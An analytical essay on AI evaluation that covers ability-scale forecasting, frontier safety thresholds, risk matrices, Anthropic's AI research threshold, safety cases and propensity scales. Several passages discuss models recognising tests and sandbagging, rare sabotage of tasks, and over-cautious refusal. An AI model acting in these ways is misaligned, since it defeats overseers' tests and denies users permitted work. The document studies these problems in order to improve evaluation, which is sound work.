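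A task's volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete it. Benchmark designers can make a test harder by bundling easy problems together. If a model gets simple sums right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A question that requires all ten therefore makes the model look worse at arithmetic than it is.

Unguessability is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. Adding or removing options changes how often models succeed without changing what they need to know. Unguessability is a percentage, unlike the other 18 ratings, and it brings the total to 19 numbers per question.

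### From answers to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues score a model on each ability by fitting a logistic curve to its success rate at each demand level. Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve for its Capabilities Index, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of the demand level. The ability score is the level at which the model's chance of success is 50%, so a model that scores 4 should get about half of the level 4 questions right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

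Most questions require several abilities at once, which makes it hard to isolate one. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question towards an ability's curve only if it isn't rated higher on any other ability. For example, a question at level 4 for natural science and level 5 for logic doesn't count towards the natural science curve. This left 3,785 questions for the natural science curve of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The model's natural science ability came out at 4.3.

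The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If the testers added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, its average accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level and its ability score would stay the same. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models the testers include, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index or the results of a factor analysis.

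The curve is less reliable for models that pass most level 5 questions, because their scores depend heavily on an artificial data point. Zhou and colleagues add this point, at which the model always fails questions of level 20, and give it as much weight as all the real data together. It has little effect on the score of a model that fails most level 5 questions.

### Two ways of making a forecast

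Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds three of the demands, but its second ability is two levels too low, so they predict that it will fail and can explain why.

The journal *Nature* published the work in 2026, and the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) has a formula that turns such comparisons into a forecast. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability and converts the gap into a chance of success with a logistic curve. For the example, this gives:

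| Ability | Model | Question | Gap | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

The formula then combines the four chances with a generalized mean, as Fourati did with the AGI Score. The full version covers all 18 ratings and adds a term for guessing. An ordinary average gives 67%, the geometric mean gives 52%, and the setting that worked best in tests, p = 0.25, gives 57%. Success is therefore slightly more likely than not under the formula, although the verbal explanation was that the model would fail.

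The problem gets worse as more scales are added. If a model is three levels above the demand on 17 scales and two levels below it on one other, the geometric mean gives a predicted chance of success of about 85%. A model that lacks one necessary ability will usually fail, but the formula lets the other abilities make up for most of the gap. The formula can still rank questions sensibly, because it would give an even higher chance to a question without the shortfall.

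Most of the published forecasts come from a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than from this formula or the ability scores. Zhou and colleagues train a separate forest for each model on the 19 ratings of each question and on whether the model got it right. The model's profile is not an input. A forest might learn, for instance, that a certain model tends to fail when logic is at level 4 and volume is above 3.

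In its note criticising factor analysis, the ADeLe Team describes the forecasts as the result of matching a model's profile with a question's demands. The formula does that, but its predictions are clearly worse than the forest's. Most of the impressive results are therefore evidence that the question ratings are informative, not that the 18 ability scores are accurate.

### How good the forecasts were

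Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, answered 10% of the questions correctly, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84%.

They measured the forecasts' discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher forecast than one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and results. If a model succeeds on 70% of the questions forecast at 80%, the gap for that group is ten percentage points.

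The two alternative predictors used the text of a question instead of its ratings. One averaged numerical representations of the words, an old and fairly crude method. The other was a small Llama model that Zhou and colleagues trained to predict from a question's text whether a given model would answer it correctly. The table shows averages across the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

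| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings: discrimination | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Ratings: calibration error | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Word averages: discrimination | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Word averages: calibration error | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Trained Llama: discrimination | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Trained Llama: calibration error | 4% | 8% | 12% |

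On familiar tasks, the trained Llama discriminated as well as the ratings did, but it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The forest's time excludes the time needed to rate the questions, which is done only once. The ratings did better than Llama in the harder tests, in which Zhou and colleagues removed a whole task or a whole benchmark from the training data. This result matters most to someone planning a new use. A model's overall accuracy does not help choose between questions, because it gives every question the same forecast.

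The advantage is much smaller for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On new benchmarks, discrimination for GPT-4o was 0.83 with the ratings and 0.74 with the trained Llama. For o1 it was 0.71 and 0.70. For all six reasoning models in the study, the gap was between about 0.01 and 0.04. Reasoning models have since become standard, so the average in the table probably overstates how much the ratings would help today. The ratings were still clearly better calibrated. For o1, the calibration error was about 2% with the ratings and 10% with the trained Llama.

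Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Their explanation is plausible, because a forecaster needs examples of failure to learn what causes it. They expect harder and more varied questions to help, but have not yet shown that these would restore the lead.

### What the benchmarks turned out to require

Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, without running any model on it. Zhou and colleagues look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions don't cover a good range of levels on the ability it is supposed to measure. It lacks specificity if its questions also vary a lot in the levels of other abilities they require.

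The researchers found that benchmarks often test abilities they don't claim to measure, and often cover too narrow a range of difficulty. The Civil Service Examination benchmark claims to measure logical reasoning, but its questions make considerable demands on almost every ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model may therefore fail them for lack of knowledge and be scored as poor at logic. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't separate a good model from a very good one. Most of the 20 benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds.

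The ADeLe Team later published validity percentages for 14 of the benchmarks. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. Olympiad mathematics scored 33%, chemistry 25%, and two others 17%. The remaining nine, including the law school admission test and a benchmark called Reasoning, scored 0%.

These percentages make the benchmarks look worse than they are. Each seems to be the number of abilities that a benchmark is meant to measure and does measure, divided by the number that fit either description. A benchmark that measured its one intended ability perfectly but also required three others would get 25%, and it is hard to write a difficult science question that doesn't require reading. A benchmark can also lose credit for an ability if all its questions require about the same amount of it, so the law school admission test can get 0% even though nobody could pass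 it without logic. A low percentage is a good reason not to treat an average score as a measure of one ability, but the questions can still be useful, since ADeLe consists of these same questions, sorted in a different way.

### Where the ability scores go wrong

An analysis posted in 2026 used ADeLe's ability scores for 21 models to study progress over time. The analysts combined the 18 scales into ten groups, plotted each group's scores against the models' release dates, and drew a trend line through the models that were the best yet when released. Nearly all the trends were straight lines, with no sign of slowing. In every group, at least one model had scored above level 5.

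The analysts also gave several reasons for caution. No question in the collection is rated above 5, so a score of 7 is an extrapolation from questions that the model mostly gets right. Few questions reach even level 5. The ADeLe Team's charts include only 19 for attention and 48 for volume. Level 5 for volume is meant to represent at least 16 hours of work by a competent person, but Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that call for long written answers. Success on those 48 questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can do two days' work.

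All the questions are text, and the models answered without tools. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model browses websites, runs code or works with a team of other models, as many people now use AI to do. The software around a model can greatly affect its score, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. None of the 21 models was from Anthropic, so the best available abilities may have been higher than the trends indicate.

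The most serious fault is in how ADeLe isolates each ability, which the analysts illustrate with a hypothetical case. A question requires level 4 in formal science, such as mathematics, and level 3 in natural science. A model has an ability of 6 in formal science but only 1 in natural science, so it fails for lack of biology knowledge. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal science, because that is the higher demand, and leaves the question out of the natural science curve.

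This error makes a model's abilities look more even than they are, yet their unevenness is the main reason to publish a profile instead of a single score. If a model were equally good at everything, the highest demand would be the one most likely to make it fail, and the method would work well. The supplement acknowledges that the curves may be poorly calibrated when questions mix several demands.

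In another of the analysts' cases, one question is rated level 5 for logic and no higher than 2 on any other scale, while another is rated level 5 on every scale. The second is surely harder, but both count equally towards a model's logic score. Abilities can also substitute for one another. Suppose a question asks for the exact distance between two remote villages and supplies documents from which a model could work it out. The question would be rated high for reading, geometry and arithmetic, but a model that already knew the distance would need none of those abilities.

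The analysts expected a better method to leave their overall trends about the same, which is reasonable, since models have improved at nearly everything. A better method is more likely to change comparisons between two abilities of a single model.

### Tying the levels to the world's population

An ability of 4 means little to most people. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to express the levels in terms of how many people in the world could answer a question. Doing so would also test the rule of thumb that the Sally and Anne question breaks.

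Because nobody has given an exam to a representative sample of humanity, Romero and colleagues started with tests whose results are public, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the ICAR reasoning puzzles. They gave a language model a question, a description of the people who took it, and their success rate. On one PISA question, for example, 19% of the 15-year-olds could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model then estimated what percentage of everyone alive would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and other differences.

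They convert the estimated share p into a level with

level = log₁₀(√10 / p)

A question is at level 1 if 32% of people would succeed at it, and each further level divides that share by ten.

There are no worldwide results to compare the estimates with, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and asked them to estimate the rate for all test-takers. On the ICAR puzzles, the best model's estimates were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 for using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate.

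On TIMSS, the best model's estimates were off by 12.1 points and the unadjusted subgroup rates were off by 12.9, so the adjustment barely helped. It also made the relative difficulty of the questions less accurate, since the correlation with the true rates was 0.71 for the best model's estimates and 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. The results also depended on the country. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

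Romero and colleagues regard the difference between countries as a useful measure of cultural distance and hope that better models will reduce this difference. But an estimate for the whole world has to cover the countries where the method fails. It also has to include adults who never went to school, who differ more from the pupils in TIMSS than pupils in one country differ from those in another.

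Romero and colleagues used the estimates anyway to check whether each step up ADeLe's scales makes questions ten times harder for people. It doesn't seem to, since one step divides the share of people who succeed by about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and only 1.6 for comprehension. For modelling other minds, questions with higher ratings were easier by these estimates, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a lack of examples. The exact figures depend on doubtful estimates, but differences this large suggest that a 5 in comprehension and a 5 in volume are not equal achievements. Charts that plot all 18 abilities on the same axes encourage readers to compare levels across abilities as if they were equal.

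The analysts of the 21 models had access to Romero and colleagues' data but considered the worldwide extrapolation too fragile to use. Instead, they used the success rates of 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 TIMSS questions to define a hypothetical pupil who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of pupils got right and fails all the others. This stands in for a pupil at about the top fifth. Models overtook this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales where a comparison was possible. No real pupil is this consistent, but the comparison is based on real pupils' answers.

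### Whether good forecasts make the abilities real

Zhou and colleagues' supplement includes several tests in which they removed some of the ratings and retrained the forests. These tests are the most useful evidence on whether the forecasts depend on the particular list of abilities.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
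| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Everything except those three | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 11 broader groups | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The ratings for abilities and knowledge improve the forecasts. Without them, discrimination on new benchmarks falls from 0.75 to 0.64. But the forecasts hardly depend on how the list divides those abilities. Merging the 19 ratings into 11 makes almost no difference on new benchmarks, and neither does discarding 13 of the 19. These results would look much the same if logic and quantitative reasoning were one ability in language models instead of two.

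Zhou and colleagues reply that different models need different ratings. Logical reasoning is the second most useful rating for forecasting the performance of Meta's models but isn't among the top ten for DeepSeek's. A list shortened to suit one developer's models could therefore fail for another's. This is a sensible reason to keep a long list for forecasting, but it would apply even if some entries overlapped.

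They also compared their list with two others, using the formula instead of the forests. Discrimination was 0.76 with ADeLe's ratings, 0.70 with Bloom's taxonomy (a list of six educational goals that runs from remembering to evaluating) and 0.67 with a list of six things people use chatbots for. So some lists predict worse than others. But ADeLe's list is three times as long as either of the others, and it includes volume and atypicality, which would improve the forecasts whatever abilities were listed with them. The ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of list is "not that relevant" as long as researchers build predictive models and use them to select the dimensions that matter. That is good advice for forecasters, but it concedes in effect that successful forecasts can't show that one list is the true one.

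A rating can also predict failure correctly but for the wrong reason. GPT-4o may give long stories with many characters high ratings for modelling other minds, while a model may fail on them because it loses track of the details. Researchers could test for this with pairs of questions that differ in only one demand, such as two equally long stories of which only one requires understanding a character's false belief. If models with low scores for modelling other minds failed mainly on the false-belief version, and models with high scores passed both, the ability score would help explain the failures.

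Someone deciding whether to give a model a task can use the forecasts without knowing why the model fails. A developer who wants to fix the model needs to know the cause, because training it to understand false beliefs would waste money if its problem is with long stories.

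## Lists of dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds

ADeLe's forecasts show where a model is likely to fail. The companies that build the most advanced models keep separate lists of tests for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the worry is that a model will succeed. They set these out in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for identifying and handling severe risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have one.

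*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual short list of dangerous capabilities. Developers test whether a model can automate sophisticated cyberattacks, do AI research by itself, or help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some also test whether it could deceive people and escape their control. For each category, the company names a risk threshold, a level of capability at which it commits to act. A typical threshold for weapons is the ability to give substantial help to people with only a basic technical background.

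These frameworks don't combine scores into a total. Crossing any one threshold requires a response, so a model's weak chemistry skills don't offset strong hacking skills.

### One category from test to decision

For biological weapons, assessment starts with threat modelling, in which developers and outside biologists write out how an attack might happen and what would stop most people from carrying it out. They then choose from three types of assessment, which differ greatly in cost.

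The least resource-intensive test is a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. Testers might use LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, and WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that a weapon-maker might want. They word questions in several ways and check whether the model was unable to answer or refused to. If the new model scores consistently lower than the old one, the developer can stop there. A model with similar scores can also pass if it will have the same safeguards as the old one.

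Relative assessment is a shortcut that relies on the correlations factor analysis finds between benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that two models could do equally well on general tests and still differ in a narrow area that matters for weapons. Relative assessment also can't be used to clear the most capable model yet built, unless existing safeguards are enough for that model.

If a model doesn't pass, the developer can move on to a bottleneck assessment. Suppose the biologists think most novices would get stuck on the laboratory work. Testers then check whether the model can get a novice through laboratory protocols. If it can't, the developer concludes that the risk would be low even if anyone could use the model. That conclusion depends on the biologists' choice of bottleneck, because laboratory work wouldn't stop an attacker who can hire a trained technician.

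The most direct method is a threat simulation. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare their success rates. This is expensive, so the groups tend to be small. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it, the success rate is 15 percentage points higher with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −8 to +38 points. The model may therefore be useless to an attacker, or it may make success several times as likely.

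When a model crosses the threshold, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards and security measures. Others call for another assessment of the model with safeguards in place before the company decides whether to release it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies often run the different assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them.

### What a short list misses

A fixed list covers only the hazards its writers thought of. A criminal could use a model to phone a company's help desk, talk an employee into resetting a password, and then search the company's network for anything valuable. The hacking may be well below the threshold for cyberattacks, and persuasion isn't among the Frontier Model Forum's usual categories. Separate tests could therefore clear a model that is dangerous because it can both persuade and hack.

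Separate thresholds also don't limit the total risk. If a company accepts a 1% chance of disaster in each of ten unrelated categories, and its model poses a 0.9% chance in every one, the model passes all ten thresholds even though the chance of at least one disaster is 8.6%.

The best defence of short lists is that a threat simulation takes months and needs specialists, so a company that had to assess fifty hazards would probably assess most of them badly. Companies can also revise their lists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, notes changes to the company's thresholds for AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Revision is a fair reply to concerns about hazards that nobody has listed yet, but it doesn't help with combinations, because the new entries would also be tested separately.

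### From capability to harm

Even a perfect test of capability would leave out much of what determines harm. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the report, describes how Anthropic discovered that its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, had contained a gap for eleven months. Anthropic then took a more pessimistic view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The model's capabilities had not changed, so a capability test would have given the same result before and after the discovery.

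To judge the risk a capability poses, an assessor has to consider how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

A risk grid can rank one risk above another that has a larger expected loss. In the simplest grid, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A risk above both lines is high, a risk below both is low, and any other risk is medium. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.1 is therefore medium, while one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.4 is low. Expected loss is probability times severity, which gives 0.051 for the medium risk and 0.16, about three times as much, for the low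 one.

One might hope that such mistakes happen only near the lines. Cox showed that they can affect every risk on the grid if severe harms are rarer than mild ones, as they often are. In this table, probability and severity always add up to 0.75:

| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
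| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every risk rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every risk rated low, so a manager who used the grid to decide what to fix first would do worse than one who chose at random.

A defender of matrices could say that expected loss isn't the only thing that matters, because people may reasonably worry more about catastrophes than about frequent small losses. That could justify ranking the last row of the table above the middle ones, but not the ratings in Cox's first example, where the lower-rated risk is also the more severe one. More rows and columns would make the errors smaller, but some would remain.

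### When a test finds nothing

A model that fails a test of a dangerous capability may still have it. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, testers who try it 30 times have a 55% chance of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, which is enough if they can tell which attempt worked. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluating AI agents distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that they all do. The chance of at least one success usually matters more for dangerous capabilities, while a business that wants a reliable product cares about the chance that every attempt succeeds.

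Testers also see only what a model does with the prompts and software they give it. A different harness greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and a criminal with more time than the testers might find a similar improvement.

The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. It might refuse requests that it would accept elsewhere, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5, it looked for deliberate underperformance and used an assurance checklist to ask OpenAI about matters that outsiders could not test. This was sensible, but it meant that the evidence for a safe result included OpenAI's own answers.

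Success on a test is more informative than failure. If a model completes an attack in a realistic simulation, it can do at least that much, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. It is therefore easier to show that a model has crossed a threshold than to show that it hasn't, and a company that wants to release a model usually needs to show that it hasn't.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

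Another problem is that models now pass the tests of AI research ability. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated by August 2026, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show whether newer models were better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Anthropic had to use other evidence to judge whether models had reached its AI research threshold, which led to an unusually public dispute about what the threshold meant.

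Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The first version set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic also admitted its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

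Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for AI research. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company doesn't think is close. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must be likely.

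In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

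On November 5, METR published a broader study of Anthropic alongside this review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

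| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

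In a November 10 filing for its public share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

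### What the wording left open

Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on the baseline. METR's main comparison was with March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace both with what the company would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. For example, if an index rose by 10 points a year during METR's baseline period and now rises by 19, the pace has increased by a factor of 1.9. If the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much was 12 points a year, the factor is 1.6. Brinsa reports METR's warning that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

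The company also needs a scale on which "twice as much progress" has a clear meaning. The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the choice of scale could determine whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it included more of Anthropic's unreleased models.

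Progress is also easy to confuse with productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded this as very loose evidence, but a speedup that large could be consistent with overall progress only doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve partly because companies use more computing power, so researchers would have to improve methods two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving methods takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times because new ideas also get harder to find. On these assumptions, a threshold of "AI doubles our researchers' productivity" would have been met much earlier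 than one of "AI doubles our progress".

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks, based on the evidence METR published, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The estimate of 1.9 can reasonably be read that way, or as showing that Anthropic had not yet crossed it. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 40%. The policy could have avoided this ambiguity by committing the company to act once the chance of having crossed a threshold reached, say, 25%, and by naming the baseline, index and models in advance. Someone would still have to estimate that chance, but a factor of 1.97 would no longer count as comfortably below 2.

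The words "or expect" have some merit, because a company that waits to observe a doubling will act late. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast about unnamed future models gives outsiders very little to check, compared with an observation for which they have the data. Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A criterion based on expectations needs a published forecast, or at least an outside reviewer who can describe the forecast.

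The required response was even vaguer than the threshold. Under the first policy, a company that reached a threshold without adequate safeguards had to pause. Under the current one, Anthropic plans to monitor its own AI development more closely, pursue ambitious security research and systematically check its models' behaviour. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not commit to following them alone. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". Better wording would have settled when Anthropic reached the threshold, but the policy would still have left unclear what the company then had to do.

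### Estimating the probability of harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing separate capability thresholds with estimates of the likelihood and severity of each harm. Engineers have used this approach for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, estimate the probability of each step, and work out which sequences contribute most to the total risk.

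For AI, the assessors first search for hazards using a taxonomy that covers a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions open to it and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm and record the evidence and assumptions behind every step. They then place each hazard's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook combines the results into a report card with an overall estimate. This method addresses two faults of short lists, because assessors have to look for unlisted hazards and can see when many small risks add up to a large one.

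The estimates are much weaker than those for a power station, as Wisakanto and colleagues partly acknowledge. Engineers can divide a reactor into parts, and they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. A language model has no such parts, there is no history of AI catastrophes to count, and a model may cause harm in a way that assessors did not anticipate. Uncertainties also multiply. If a disaster requires four steps, and assessors know the probability of each only to within a factor of ten, the combined estimate can span a factor of 10,000.

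Bands bring back a milder form of Cox's problem. Suppose one harm has a 1.1% chance of costing $1.1 million and another has a 0.9% chance of costing $9 million. With tenfold bands that start at 1% and $1 million, the two harms share a severity band but the first is in a higher likelihood band, so it ranks higher even though its expected loss is $12,100 and the other's is $81,000. An error of this kind between neighbouring ratings is always smaller than a factor of ten with these bands, but has no limit in Cox's grid, which has a single line at 0.5.

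The written assumptions may be more useful than the numbers. A critic who disagrees with a final estimate of 0.1% can say little about the number itself, but can object to the claim that attackers won't have access to a laboratory.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. The developer also has to explain why the tests are sufficient, which a list of tests does not require.

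Anthropic's August report takes much this form in its section on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions). The argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that the company has considered the right threats. A reader who doubts the last claim can dispute it directly. But a long argument can be weaker than its parts. If a conclusion depended on eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there would be only a 66% chance that all of them were. Arguments with overlapping safeguards are stronger, because one safeguard can fail without undermining the conclusion.

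The greater weakness is that whoever writes a safety case usually knows the conclusion in advance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

An outside reviewer can catch some of this. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the way the questions were framed and the decision to count one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that Anthropic had left out the danger of a large acceleration before full automation, which became the central issue that autumn. METR still accepted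 the conclusion, based on its own tests and other evidence that had since appeared. Because the conclusion was probably right despite the bad argument, a reader who checked only whether a catastrophe followed would not have found the faults.

### Scales for propensities

None of these methods measures what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a February 2026 paper by a group that includes some of ADeLe's authors, proposes scales for these tendencies, or propensities. More of an ability is better, or at least no worse, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, an assistant with too little caution deletes files without asking, and one with too much refuses to delete any.

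The paper therefore gives each task an ideal band and models the chance of success with two logistic curves, one that rises at the lower edge of the band and one that falls at the upper edge. An AI model uses written rubrics to estimate where the band lies. The researchers shifted models' propensities in either direction and found that scores from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensities and abilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

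Measuring a model's tendencies directly is better than inferring its behaviour from its abilities. But choosing the right band for a tendency is a value judgement, since a bank and a games studio would want different amounts of caution. A model that recognises a test could also show a tendency that it doesn't have elsewhere. This is more worrying in a test of tendencies than in a test of ability, because almost any model can behave well for a short time.

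Average tendencies are also a poor guide to rare acts. A model that sabotages one task in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without sabotaging any. If a company gave it a million tasks a day, it would sabotage about a hundred of them daily.

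## Scorecards that grade companies' safety practices

Companies write their own thresholds and safety cases, and usually judge for themselves whether they have kept to them. Several outside groups have responded by grading the companies. They work mostly from published policies, news reports and companies' answers to surveys, because they rarely see confidential information.

### An early rubric

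*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade frontier safety frameworks when only four companies had published one. Its seven criteria are grouped into effectiveness (whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company is likely to follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can check). Graders give each criterion one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

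Twenty-one indicators clarify the criteria. To judge a framework's credibility, for example, graders consider whether it explains how its measures would reduce risk, whether experiments or case studies support that explanation, and whether experts agree with it. Outside experts could grade by survey, or discuss their grades in a workshop and then revise them. An auditor with access to staff and confidential documents could also do the grading.

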